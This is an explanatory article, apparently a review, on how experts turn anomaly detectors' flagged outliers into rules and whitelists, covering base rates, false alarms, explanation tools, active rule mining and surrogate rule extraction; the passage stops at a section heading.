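# Expert review of anomaly detector outputs: turning flagged outliers into rules to approve or whitelist

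## Why flagged outliers need an expert's judgement

Anomaly detection software automatically searches data for records that do not fit the usual pattern. Phone companies use it to find faulty equipment, banks to find fraud, factories to find failing machines and security teams to find intruders. The software measures how unusual a record is, but whether the record matters often depends on facts that are not in the data, such as a football match or a planned software upgrade. Organisations therefore have experts who know the business review the flagged records and decide which patterns need a response. The experts can also write those decisions down as rules for the next time.

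### One busy evening at a football ground

A mobile-phone mast serves one or more areas called cells. When a phone moves from one cell to another, the network passes its connection to the new cell. This is called a handover. A cell beside a stadium might have a handful of failed handovers on a quiet evening and hundreds during a match.

The operator runs a *detector*, a statistical or AI model that scores how unusual each record from its cells is. The detector flags every record whose score is beyond a *threshold* the operator sets. The match evening's score is well beyond the threshold, so the record is an *outlier*, meaning it is statistically unusual, whether or not it matters. An *anomaly* is an outlier that matters for the purpose at hand. If the purpose is to find broken equipment, the stadium record is not an anomaly, because the cell is merely busy. *Active Rule Mining for Multivariate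 Anomaly Detection in Radio Access Networks* (Isaac and Isaac, 2025) describes the same kind of case, drawn from work at the equipment maker Ericsson. The handover rate normally spikes when many users are active, and a detector that scores several measurements together will tend to flag the spike anyway.

The words "for the purpose at hand" matter in that definition because a team that plans where to build new masts might want to know about every match evening. The data are the same for both teams, so no improvement to the detector will reveal which team is using it. *From Explanation to Action* (Ding, Seleznev and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from finance, where Christmas sales produce spikes that are real and large but of no interest to a fraud analyst.

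Until somebody looks, the match evening is a *flagged case*: a record, or a run of consecutive records, that the detector reports and nobody has yet judged. Once an engineer has looked, it becomes a *false alarm*, a flagged case that turns out not to be an anomaly. (The detector has not malfunctioned. The evening *was* unusual.)

The engineer could close the case and do the same again at the next home game, but writing a *rule* saves work. A rule is a readable condition on named variables, tied to a response. One rule might open a repair ticket when handover failures are far above this cell's usual level but the number of active users is near its usual level. On the match evening, high failures came with high load, so the engineer can instead *whitelist* that combination, which means recording it as expected so that it no longer raises an alarm. Whitelists also cause problems, because people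 add entries far more often than they remove them, as *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) found in a public collection of security rules.

Rules and whitelists also go out of date. Suppose a developer builds a large housing estate next to the stadium. Load that used to occur only on match days now occurs every evening, so the old threshold flags it every evening. This is *concept drift*, a lasting change in normal behaviour that makes old models, thresholds or rules wrong. A match does not cause drift, because load returns to normal afterwards.

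### Why false alarms dominate

A better detector reduces this work less than one might expect, because real faults are so rare. If 20 of 1,000,000 records come from real faults, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the healthy records will catch 18 faults and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Of the roughly 1,018 alerts the engineer receives, only 18, or 1.8%, are real.

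In general, if *p* is the share of records that are real faults, *d* the share of faults that the detector catches, and *f* the share of healthy records that it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* at 20 in a million, *pd* can never exceed 0.00002, however good the detector is at catching faults. Almost everything then turns on *f*:

| Faults caught | Healthy records wrongly flagged | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
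|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 18 | 10 | 64% |

A perfect catch rate barely moves the result.

The argument comes from computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applies it to a common mistake with probabilities, which is to ignore how rare something is to begin with. If a medical test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson's example in security is a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write a million log records a day. If there are two intrusions a day and each touches ten records, only 20 of the million records involve an intrusion.

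Axelsson calculated that for two-thirds of alarms to be real at the imagined site, even a detector that misses nothing could wrongly flag at most about one record in 100,000. The anomaly detectors with published test results at the time had false alarm rates orders of magnitude higher. Those detectors are long obsolete, but the formula doesn't depend on how a detector works, so it still applies to current ones. Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how many false alarms people will tolerate, but studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills suggested that most lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false.

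Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but also misses some real faults, and lowering it has the reverse effect. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a large internet company where over-sensitive thresholds flagged normal fluctuations day after day. One of the company's systems had 59,607 active alert rules.

The calculation depends on how rare real anomalies are, though, and in some alert streams a much larger share of alerts are worth pursuing. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on criminal money. In one month of live use with three analysts, the system raised 302 alerts, of which 89% were worth pursuing. The older rules raised 211 a month, of which 61% were. One month is a short trial, but the result is a reason to measure the yield rather than assume it is 2%. An expert who receives ten alerts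 a day, nine of them good, has a different job from one who receives a thousand.

### What one security team's alerts turned out to be

Organisations rarely publish what became of their alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a valuable exception. It covers 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the security operations centre (the team that watches for attacks and responds to them) of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The daily average fell from about 134,000 in the first part of that period to about 24,000 in the second, by which time the centre had better-tuned rules and a router that blocked many attackers automatically. Even after the blocking, nearly 14,000 alerts a day remained for a team of nine.

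Yang and colleagues sorted 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause. Successful attacks caused 1,114 of them (0.01%), and failed attacks caused 27%. The largest group, 49%, were what security analysts call benign triggers, meaning the alert correctly matched the activity it was written to match, but the activity had a legitimate business explanation. The cause of the remaining 24% was unknown.

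About seven million alerts were benign triggers, which had harmless causes like the football match. About 2.7 million of these came from outside firms that were testing the centre's defences by arrangement. Another 1.4 million arose mostly because partner organisations ran websites on the centre's machines, which looks much like an intruder taking over a machine. The alerts did not show these causes, so two of the centre's analysts had to go through the categories with the researchers, build lists of known addresses, and in some cases ask users and administrators what they had been doing. The address with the most active days in the data, 573, looked like a persistent attacker but was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking router, without documenting it.

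Most of these alerts came from rules that people had written, so the figures do not measure the accuracy of statistical detectors. The centre also runs an unusually open research network, and Yang and colleagues do not expect their numbers to apply to every organisation. The 49% is a minimum for that centre, because they counted only cases with clear evidence. In interviews for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), practitioners elsewhere likewise said that most of the alerts they treat as false positives are benign triggers.

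In the three successful attacks where rarity could be calculated, the combination of alerts on the victim's machine was rare enough to stand out from ordinary traffic. This is some evidence, though from only three cases, that outliers are a sensible place to start looking. However, 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 set off no network alert at all, so an expert who reviews only flagged cases will never see them.

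Hospitals have a similar problem with intensive-care alarms. An alarm is actionable if staff are expected to intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of alarms were actionable. A review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, gives a range of 72% to 99% non-actionable in older observational work. The evidence for banks is mainly opinion. *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey in which 52% of firms called false positives a highly significant problem in monitoring staff communications, but Shield, which sells monitoring software, commissioned the survey.

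### Why a score or a chart does not settle the matter

A score cannot distinguish the match evening from a broken antenna, because both may be equally unusual. Analysts commonly look next at which variables drove the score, and the best-known tool for this is SHAP. It uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. For each variable, SHAP calculates how much the score changes when that variable is added to every possible subset of the others, then takes a weighted average of those changes. The resulting shares add up to the difference between the record's score and a baseline. LIME, a related tool, fits a simple linear model around the record and uses the model's weights to show how much each variable matters.

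Suppose SHAP produces a bar chart for the match evening with long bars for handover failures and active users. The chart fairly describes why this record scored highly, but it contains no general claim for an engineer to judge, and next week's match will produce another chart. An engineer could accept or reject a claim such as "when load is high, high handover failures are expected", or restrict it to cells near stadiums. The lack of such claims is Isaac and Isaac's main complaint about both tools, and Ding and colleagues add that explanations alone give analysts little guidance about what to do.

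Averaging over many cases does not solve this problem. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) reports mean SHAP values across all flagged transactions: 0.412 for the amount, 0.287 for the frequency, 0.198 for a change of location and 0.103 for the hour. The amount matters most, but the ranking doesn't show which amounts are suspicious or in combination with what, so nobody could block a payment based on it. In the same study, five audit and compliance professionals reviewed 20 flagged transactions and said that the explanations gave them wording for their audit findings, so per-case explanations are useful for writing up individual cases.

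SHAP charts may not even describe the detector accurately. When SHAP leaves a variable out, it fills in a value from a background sample that the analyst chooses. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that one common variant can credit variables the model never uses, because they are correlated with ones it does use. In the stadium's cell, traffic volume could get a bar even if the detector looked only at the number of users. According to *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues, 2026), most benchmarks for time-series data measure only how well a detector finds anomalies, not whether it identifies the right variables. To make that check possible, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues injected faults into a storage system with 171 measurements and recorded which measurements each fault directly affected.

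The most direct evidence on whether explanation charts help people decide comes from fraud review. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,735 reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who saw cases with one of eight variants of SHAP-style explanation or with none. No variant made decisions more accurate, but the explanations did make participants more confident. The models were classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, so the result may not transfer exactly to outlier detectors. Explanations seem unlikely to help more there, though, because nobody has labelled the data and the expert has less information.

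Alternatively, the expert can judge general statements. The detector flags records, and software merges consecutive ones and groups similar cases under shared conditions, as in the method that Isaac and Isaac built at Ericsson. Each condition becomes a proposed rule, which an expert approves with a response, changes, or rejects by whitelisting the pattern. New flagged cases are then checked against the rules, and only those that match none go back to the expert as unknowns. As normal behaviour changes, someone has to check the old rules again.

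## Grouping flagged cases into conditions an expert can read

Isaac and Isaac developed active rule mining for a phone operator that had more than 2,400 flagged cases and no efficient way to check them. The cases came from two months of data on 3,000 cells, with 20 variables for each cell. Active rule mining groups cases that have the same variables unusually high, the same variables unusually low and the rest near their usual level. The cases formed 126 groups, so the operator's engineers could check a few examples from each group instead of every case.

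### How active rule mining works

The method needs the data and a list of the records that the detector flagged. It works with any detector and has five steps.

1. Choose a *context*, which is the set of records to compare a flagged case with. For each variable, the context could be all the values from the same cell, from every cell in a region or from the whole network, always within a time window such as the last 30 days.
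2. Calculate a *reference statistic*, the typical value of each variable in its context. The median is a simple choice, and the mean or the mean plus one standard deviation would also work. Leave out the flagged records, so that outliers cannot shift the standard that the software judges them by.
3. Merge consecutive outliers, if the data form a time series. When the interval between one flagged record and the next is within a set limit, for example 15 minutes, treat them as one case. The merged case has a start time, an end time, a duration and a single value for each variable, such as the mean or the maximum.
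4. Code each variable as 1 if its value is well above the reference statistic, −1 if it is well below and 0 if it is near. The resulting list of codes is the case's *condition vector*.
5. Look for the vector among those found so far. If it is already there, add one to its count. If not, add it to the list.

Each entry on the finished list is a proposed rule with a blank space for the response, ready for an engineer to judge.

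Step 4 needs a definition of "well above". If *x* is the value, *r* the reference statistic and θ a threshold that the designer sets, there are two possible tests:

| Test | Code 1 if | Code −1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | *x* − *r* > θ | *x* − *r* < −θ |
| Ratio | *x* / *r* > θ | *r* / *x* > θ |

A ratio suits variables that change by multiples, such as traffic, but makes no sense for temperatures in Celsius, which can be negative. *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Müller, 2025) shows readings from a freezer that normally runs at −81°C. They contain two outliers, a dip during a brief power cut and a rise to between −72°C and −74°C when somebody left the door open. Only the rise is likely to matter to the staff. With a difference threshold of, say, 5 degrees, the rise gets a 1 and a deep enough dip gets a −1, so they go into different groups.

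Ratios are also unreliable near zero. If a cell's usual failure rate is 0.01%, a rise to 0.02% doubles it but means almost nothing, and if the usual rate is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined. Isaac and Isaac allow designers to combine the two tests, for example by requiring both a rise of at least 50% and a rise of at least one percentage point.

The choice of context matters as much as the choice of test. A village cell that normally carries 5 GB is far below a regional median of 40 GB, so with a regional context its traffic would get a −1 in almost every flagged case. Comparing the cell with its own history solves that problem but requires 60,000 reference statistics for 3,000 cells and 20 variables. But if a cell has been faulty for the whole 30 days, its history reflects the fault too, and only a comparison with its neighbours would show that something is wrong.

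### An example with three variables

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a cell has three variables: the share of handovers that fail, uplink traffic (data phones send) and downlink traffic (data phones receive). The reference statistics are medians, and the ratio threshold is 1.5.

| Variable | Median | Code 1 above | Code −1 below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover failures | 2% | 3% | 1.3% |
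| Uplink traffic | 40 GB | 60 GB | 26.7 GB |
| Downlink traffic | 200 GB | 300 GB | 133.3 GB |

One flagged case has 8% handover failures, 12 GB of uplink traffic and 60 GB of downlink traffic. Failures are four times the median, and both kinds of traffic are less than a third of their medians, so the vector is [1, −1, −1]. This is probably a fault, because phones are failing more often to move to or from the cell and much less data is getting through. Possible causes are interference, a weak signal or a bad change to the cell's settings.

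Another flagged case has 5% failures, 90 GB of uplink traffic and 420 GB of downlink traffic. All three values are more than twice their medians, so the vector is [1, 1, 1]. This is a busy cell, like the one beside the stadium on a match evening. Isaac and Isaac show an example of each pattern from real network data and whitelist the busy one.

In words, the condition for the faulty cell is "handover failures well above normal, uplink and downlink traffic well below normal". The prototype interface lists the conditions beside the cases that match them, and the engineer can open a graph of any case before deciding.

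### What the Ericsson result shows

The 126 conditions contain an average of about 19 cases each, down from 2,400 cases in total to review. Isaac and Isaac report that the operator's staff found it much easier to judge sample cases from each condition than to judge every case, and that the method saved time and reduced human error, but they give no figures for either benefit. They also do not report how many cases were real faults, how many conditions the engineers whitelisted, or how the engineers' decisions compared with those of colleagues who judged cases one by one.

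The number of groups is weak evidence without those figures. Sorting the 2,400 cases by day of the week would produce only seven groups, but an expert would not want to make one decision for all the Tuesday cases. A grouping is useful if the cases in each group deserve the same response, and Isaac and Isaac did not test that.

Engineers look at only a sample of the cases that share a vector, so they can miss a fault mixed in with harmless cases. Suppose 50 cases share a vector, 45 from crowds and 5 from a fault. An engineer who opens three at random has about a 72% chance of seeing only crowds. If the engineer then whitelists the condition, the five fault cases are whitelisted too.

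*State Frequency Estimation for Anomaly Detection* (Cao, Panichella and colleagues, 2024) presents SEQUENT, a detector that turns measurements into a small set of codes because raw values would allow far too many combinations. SEQUENT learns how often each kind of behaviour occurs in normal network traffic, raises an alarm when one kind becomes much more common, and groups the alarms by kind of behaviour. In a public dataset of traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the largest group had 18,646 alarms, and the records behind them were labelled as coming from a spam-sending botnet.

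Cao and colleagues also describe a hypothetical analyst reviewing a group of 3,182 alarms. The analyst looks at some of the highest-ranked records, sees that they are requests to look up internet addresses, and dismisses the whole group as harmless. This would save days of work if the judgement is right. But they note that an attack that floods an address server with requests could also explain the increase, and they do not report checking this group against the labels.

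### Signs, sizes and thresholds

The three codes do not record the size of a change. With a median of 2% and a threshold of 1.5, a rise to 6% and a rise to 60% are both coded 1. An engineer might put the 6% case in next week's queue and send somebody out at once for the 60% case, but both cases fall under the same condition and so get the same response. To handle this, Isaac and Isaac let the expert add conditions by hand, such as a minimum duration or a requirement that one variable be more than twice another.

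The designer could instead use five codes, with separate ones for "high" and "very high", but this would add to the already large number of possible vectors. With 20 variables, three codes allow 3^20 vectors, or about 3.5 billion, and five codes allow about 95 trillion. Even if no more than three of the 20 variables are ever away from normal at once, three codes still allow 9,921 vectors.

The operator's data contained only 126 of these, presumably because network variables tend to move together. But two months of data will not contain every combination that can happen, so new vectors will keep appearing, and each one goes to an expert as an unknown. Many will be nearly identical to old ones. In the example, a case with 8% failures, 12 GB of uplink traffic and 133 GB of downlink traffic is [1, −1, −1], but with 134 GB of downlink traffic it is [1, −1, 0], formally a different condition.

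The number of groups depends on the threshold, but not in a simple way. The table below codes four illustrative cases with three ratio thresholds.

| Failures, uplink, downlink | Threshold 1.1 | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, 12 GB, 60 GB | [1, −1, −1] | [1, −1, −1] | [1, −1, −1] |
| 5%, 90 GB, 420 GB | [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 1] | [0, 0, 0] |
| 3.4%, 50 GB, 190 GB | [1, 1, 0] | [1, 0, 0] | [0, 0, 0] |
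| 7%, 30 GB, 110 GB | [1, −1, −1] | [1, 0, −1] | [1, 0, 0] |
| Number of groups | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A very high threshold codes everything as 0 and leaves a single group, while a very low one rarely produces a 0, so small variations count as highs and lows. Isaac and Isaac do not report which threshold produced the 126 conditions or how a different threshold would change that number. An organisation that copies the method should try several thresholds and check whether the cases in each group still belong together.

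The expert learns nothing from the row of zeros, and such rows can appear at sensible thresholds too. A detector that scores variables together may flag a record in which each value is ordinary but the combination is not. In the example, downlink traffic is normally about five times uplink traffic. A record with 2% failures, 58 GB of uplink and 140 GB of downlink traffic has a very unusual balance, but at a threshold of 1.5 all three variables get a 0. One remedy is to code the ratio of downlink to uplink traffic as a fourth variable. The ratio here is 2.4 instead of about 5, so it gets a −1, and the expert can see why the detector flagged the record.

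### One event, several cases

The count beside each condition should show the expert how often something happened, but it is accurate only if flagged records are merged into the right number of cases. Detectors often flag only part of an event. *CLOSURE* (2026) reports tests on SMD, a public collection of server measurements. In one set of 36 events, a detector that combined two kinds of score flagged at least one record in 29 events, but half or more of the anomalous records in only 14. In another set of 36, the figures were 26 and 4.

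Suppose a fault lasts two hours, which is eight 15-minute records, and the detector flags the first, second, fifth and eighth. If the software groups flagged records that are at most 15 minutes apart, it produces three cases, and the fault looks as if it happened three times. With a limit of 45 minutes, it produces one case.

If the limit is too generous, it merges unrelated events. Ahmad and Dobson (2025) face the same problem in *Extracting Resilience Events from Utility Outage Data* when they group the individual power outages that a storm causes. The simplest rule puts two outages in the same event if they overlap in time, either directly or through a chain of other outages. A single outage that takes days to repair then links everything that happens in the meantime. Ahmad and Dobson therefore cap the length of each outage when they test for overlap, but keep its true length for later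 analysis. In one of their illustrations, a three-hour cap splits a false event into two real ones.

A cap on duration is not enough for a large area, because an unrelated outage is nearly always under way somewhere in it. Ahmad and Dobson therefore also require outages to be within a set distance of each other. This distance needs tuning, because two distant outages can still be grouped through a third one between them. With both limits, the ten largest events in detailed outage records from Massachusetts closely matched documented major weather events. A phone operator could use the same duration cap. Without it, a cell that the detector flags every 15 minutes for a week becomes a single week-long case.

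Location matters for phone networks too, because one fault can affect many cells. *Scalable Context-Aware Graph Attention for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Mobile Networks* (2026) describes a fault at an outside company that carried traffic for a mobile network, which raised anomaly scores at about 30 sites in one area. Active rule mining merges records over time but not across cells, so it could count this fault as 30 cases. If those cases shared a vector, the engineer would read only one condition, but its count of 30 would make it look like a common pattern. The method has an optional setting that whitelists frequent conditions automatically, so the inflated count could cause a real fault to be whitelisted.

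Müller recommends raising an alert at the most general level that fits the facts. If a regional power cut warms hundreds of a grocery chain's refrigerators, the operations team needs one alert about the region. Müller suggests searching for a short description that identifies the affected units, such as one type of device in one region. An engineer can see where to look from that description, but not from a condition vector.

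Merging also requires choosing when to notify the engineer. Isaac and Isaac offer two settings. With delayed notification, the software waits until no new outlier has arrived within the limit, then sends one complete case. With eager notification, it sends an alert at the first outlier and another each time the case grows.

In the two-hour fault, the last flagged record comes 105 minutes after the first. With the 45-minute limit, a delayed alert would arrive about 150 minutes after the first flagged record, when the fault is already over. A limit long enough to keep the event in one group therefore also makes a delayed alert arrive later. Eager notification would send one alert immediately and three more later.

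The condition assigned to an eager alert can also change during a fault. In the first few minutes, failures may be high while traffic has not yet fallen, which gives [1, 0, 0]. Half an hour later, the same fault is [1, −1, −1]. If the engineers have assigned different responses to those two conditions, the network will start one and then the other.

The better setting depends on how much harm a delay does. Food in a warm refrigerator can't be sold after a certain time, so the grocery chain needs an immediate alert, even if more alerts follow. Someone who reviews last month's cases to write new rules can wait. Müller notes that many recent measures for comparing detectors ignore delay by design, so a high benchmark score is little evidence that a detector is fast enough for live alerts.

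Grafana's *group alert notifications*, a guide to a monitoring product, describes a middle course. One timer delays the first notification for a new group so that related alerts can join it. Another sets how long to wait before notifying people of changes to the group. With timers like these, the engineer would hear about the two-hour fault soon after it began and then get occasional updates instead of a new alarm for every outlier.

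The merged case must also have one value for each variable, and the way the software calculates that value can change the vector. Isaac and Isaac suggest, as an example, taking the maximum for variables that measure trouble and the minimum for variables that measure load. Suppose a match evening produces three flagged records:

| Record | Handover failures | Uplink | Downlink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 85 GB | 400 GB |
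| 2 | 5% | 90 GB | 420 GB |
| 3 (crowd leaving) | 3.5% | 45 GB | 210 GB |

Taking the mean of each variable gives [1, 1, 1], the harmless busy pattern. Taking the maximum for failures and the minimum for traffic gives [1, 0, 0], which looks like a fault in a quiet cell. The minimum works well for detecting a brief collapse in traffic, but here it misses the crowd.

### Grouping by explanation or by value range

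A condition vector shows how a case differs from normal, but not which differences most affected the detector's output. Some researchers instead group cases by how much each variable contributed to that output, as calculated by tools like SHAP and LIME. Ding and colleagues do this in ALARM, their toolkit for fraud analysts at the bank Capital One. The analysts who tried it found its map of the groups too complex, and several wanted to choose, split or merge the groups themselves.

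*Interpreting anomaly detection of SDSS spectra* (Ortiz and Boquien, 2025) groups galaxy spectra by what made them look unusual to a detector. A spectrum records a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength of light. Ortiz and Boquien took the 1,818 spectra that their detector scored as most unusual and used LIME to give each one a list of weights showing which wavelengths drove its score. They then removed the signs from the weights, scaled each list to the same vector length and grouped the lists with k-means, which divides items into a chosen number of groups around average values. Standard checks suggested seven groups.

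Two of the seven groups, with 441 spectra in total, consisted mainly of faulty data, such as a sharp spike at a random wavelength. Another two, with 133 spectra, came partly from the researchers' data cleaning. They had deleted a narrow band of wavelengths to remove the glow of the night sky, and the deletion cut into a real feature in galaxies at certain distances. The remaining three groups were physically distinct kinds of galaxy. An astronomer could set aside the 441 spectra in the first two groups with two decisions, the same kind of saving Ericsson wanted.

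Removing the signs would be risky in a phone network, though. A faulty cell and a match evening can both be far from normal on all three variables. If each variable contributes about the same amount to the score in both cases, a method that ignores signs will group them together. It will also group the freezer's power cut with its open door, since temperature is the only variable. However, the relative weights keep some information that condition vectors lose, because they separate a case in which failures contribute most of the score from one in which failures and traffic contribute equally.

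Explanations are also less stable than condition vectors, which an engineer can check with a calculator. LIME fits its linear model to the scores of many slightly altered copies of a record. Ortiz and Boquien found that its weights were noisy with 100 copies and stabilized with 5,000, but also changed with the number of segments each spectrum was divided into. Ding and colleagues found that different explanation methods gave noticeably different importances for the same anomalies.

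A group of similar explanations also doesn't come with a readable condition, so someone has to write one afterwards. *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2023) adds this step. In its example of a model that predicts fan failures, the method selects the ten variables with the largest average SHAP contributions, groups cases by those contributions, and then describes each group with rules in the original units. The minimum group size was 40, so a fault that had occurred only five times could not form its own group, whereas with condition vectors a single case can.

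A further option is to define each group by the range of values that its members share. Deng and Brown (2021), in *RISSAD*, built a tool that does this with help from the user. The user begins by marking some points on a scatterplot as anomalies. To help with the choice, the tool shows an isolation score, which it calculates by cutting the data at random places and counting the cuts needed to separate a point from the rest:

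isolation score = 2^(−average number of cuts / *c*)

Here *c* is a constant that adjusts for the size of the data. If *c* is 10, a point that takes 3 cuts to isolate has a score of 0.81, and a point that takes 10 cuts has a score of 0.5. Outliers take few cuts to isolate, so they have high scores.

The tool then uses k-means to divide the marked points into as many groups as the user chooses (three by default). It gives each unmarked point a similarity score based on how close the point is to the centre of the nearest group. The tool labels the point as an anomaly of that group's type if the weighted average of its isolation and similarity scores is high enough, or as normal if the average is low enough. A program that learns rules from labelled examples then describes each group, and the normal points, by ranges of values. The user can move points between groups and generate the rules again.

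Deng and Brown tested the method on four datasets with simulated users who labelled one point at a time. In most cases it was more accurate than an ordinary decision tree trained on the same labels, but when there were few labels, a detector that used none sometimes did better. They also describe an invented winemaker who wants to know what is unusual about the best of 6,497 wines. At first the rule for one group of unusual wines uses only citric acid. After the winemaker looks into three more wines, the new rule also uses acidity (pH) and sulphur dioxide. A few extra labels can change the condition an expert has to judge. Deng and Brown had not yet tested the tool with real users.

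Value ranges keep the magnitudes that condition vectors discard, so a rule could separate a 6% failure rate from a 60% one. But the ranges are in fixed units, while a condition vector compares each cell with its own reference. A rule such as "uplink traffic below 20 GB" would match a fault at the stadium but also normal traffic in the village. Fixed ranges work better for data like the wines, where the same measurement means the same thing in every record.

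## Extracting readable rules from a detector

Condition vectors describe flagged cases, but the software builds them without running the detector again, so a condition such as "handover failures well above normal, traffic well below normal" may also fit thousands of records that the detector did not flag. To write rules that match the detector's behaviour, software has to use the detector itself. It can run the detector on any record, including synthetic ones, and look for readable conditions that produce the same results. Some methods fit a decision tree to those results, some describe each group of anomalies by the values its members share, and some describe normal data and flag everything else.

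### Coverage, purity and fidelity

Three measures show how good an extracted rule or rule set is:

coverage = target anomalies that match the rule / all target anomalies

purity = normal records that do not match the rule / all normal records

fidelity = records on which the rule set and the detector agree / all records

Measuring a rule's coverage and purity requires knowing which records are truly anomalies, while measuring its fidelity requires only the detector's labels, which take almost no effort to produce.

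Purity is 1 − *f*, where *f* is the share of healthy records wrongly flagged, as in the earlier formula. When anomalies are rare, a rule with high purity can therefore still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a rule has 95% coverage and 99% purity, and there are 20 anomalies to find:

| Normal records | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 | 10 | 66% |
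| 1,000,000 | 19 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

The rule is the same in both rows. It looks excellent on a small test set, but on a day's data from a phone network it would flag more cases than the engineers could review.

Fidelity, the share of records on which a rule set agrees with the detector, can be misleadingly high when the detector flags few records. If a detector flags 1,000 records in a million, a rule set that never flags anything agrees with it 99.9% of the time.

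### Fitting a decision tree to the detector's verdicts

A *surrogate* is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Decision trees are a common choice because they consist of yes-or-no questions about named variables. Building a surrogate tree takes five steps.

1. Run the detector on a set of records and save its verdict on each one.
2. Try every possible question, such as "are handover failures above 4%?", and keep the one that best separates flagged records from the rest.
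3. Repeat step 2 inside each of the two groups this creates, until the groups are uniform or the tree reaches a depth limit.
4. Give each final group, or *leaf*, the verdict that most of its records have.
5. Write out the questions and answers that lead to each leaf. Each of these paths is a rule.

Step 2 needs a measure of how mixed a group is, commonly the Gini index, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the group's records that are flagged. The index is 0 when all or none of the records are flagged and 0.5 when half are.

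Suppose, for illustration, that a detector has flagged 20 of 1,000 records, which gives a Gini index of 0.039. Splitting the records by whether handover failures are above 4% gives a group of 50 above the threshold, 18 of them flagged, and a group of 950 at or below it, 2 of them flagged. The average index of the two groups, weighted by size, is 0.027. Of the 50 records, 17 have uplink traffic below 25 GB, and 16 of those are flagged. The resulting rule is that records with handover failures above 4% and uplink traffic below 25 GB are flagged.

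*Fidelity* can also describe a single leaf. *ReasonX* (2026), a method for reasoning about such trees, defines it as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same verdict as the leaf, which here is 16/17, or 94%. The whole tree disagrees with the detector on 5 records, one it wrongly flags and four it misses, so its overall fidelity is 99.5%. The four missed records are a fifth of everything the detector flagged, but a tree with no questions, which flags nothing, would still have a fidelity of 98%.

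Security detectors usually learn from normal data alone, because attacks are rare and hard to label, so there may be almost no flagged records to fit a decision tree to. One remedy, EGDT, generates new records, runs the detector on them and fits the tree to the results. Another, Trustee, builds many trees and looks for one that agrees closely with the detector. A third trains the tree on the detector's scores instead of its yes-or-no outputs. *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (2026) instead builds its surrogate rules incrementally as records arrive.

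### Describing a group of anomalies by its values

A decision tree first splits all the records on a single question, so it is a clumsy way to describe several unrelated kinds of fault. *Explaining Anomalies in Groups with Characterizing Subspace Rules* (Macha and Akoglu, 2017) introduces x-PACS, a method that looks for a separate short description of each kind. It needs known anomalies and normal records as input.

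1. For each variable, find the ranges in which the anomalies concentrate. The method draws a smooth curve of how dense the anomalies are at each value and keeps the ranges under the peaks, using several cut-offs so that it gets both narrow and wide ranges.
2. Discard ranges that contain too few anomalies, then combine the others into pairs, triples and so on. Adding a condition can only remove anomalies, so a combination that already has too few is not worth extending. Keep the combinations that contain few normal records.
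3. Replace each combination of ranges with a tighter rounded shape, an ellipsoid, that leaves out as many normal records as possible.
4. Choose the short list of shapes that describes all the anomalies in the fewest bits. This favours narrow ranges, little overlap and few normal records.

Macha and Akoglu illustrate the method with photographs of faces, in which each pixel is a variable. The normal photographs show people in black T-shirts without beards or sunglasses. Nine photographs are anomalies: eight show people with sunglasses, a white T-shirt or both, and one shows a person with a beard. The method finds two rules, each using one pixel. One covers six photographs and the other covers five, with three in both, so together they cover all eight. The method reports the bearded person as an outlier that belongs to no group. Although the rules are short, a reader can't interpret a condition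 on one pixel without knowing what the pixel shows, such as part of a pair of sunglasses.

The rounded shapes also make the rules a little less readable than they look. With two variables, a record is inside the shape if

((*x*₁ − *c*₁) / *r*₁)² + ((*x*₂ − *c*₂) / *r*₂)² ≤ 1,

where the *c*s give the centre and the *r*s the half-widths. Suppose a group of faults is centred on 8% handover failures and 12 GB of uplink traffic, with half-widths of 3 percentage points and 8 GB. An engineer would naturally read this as "failures of 5% to 11% and uplink of 4 to 20 GB". A case with 10% failures and 18 GB fits both ranges but is just outside the shape, because its sum is 1.007.

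An operator without labelled faults could give x-PACS the detector's flagged cases instead. Match evenings would then form a group with a clear rule, as the faults do, and an engineer would have to decide which rule should lead to a repair ticket. A fault that has happened only once would get no rule. Macha and Akoglu also set the minimum number of anomalies and the maximum number of normal records per range as counts rather than percentages, so their purity limit is meaningful only if the data contain a realistic number of normal records.

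### Describing normal data and flagging the rest

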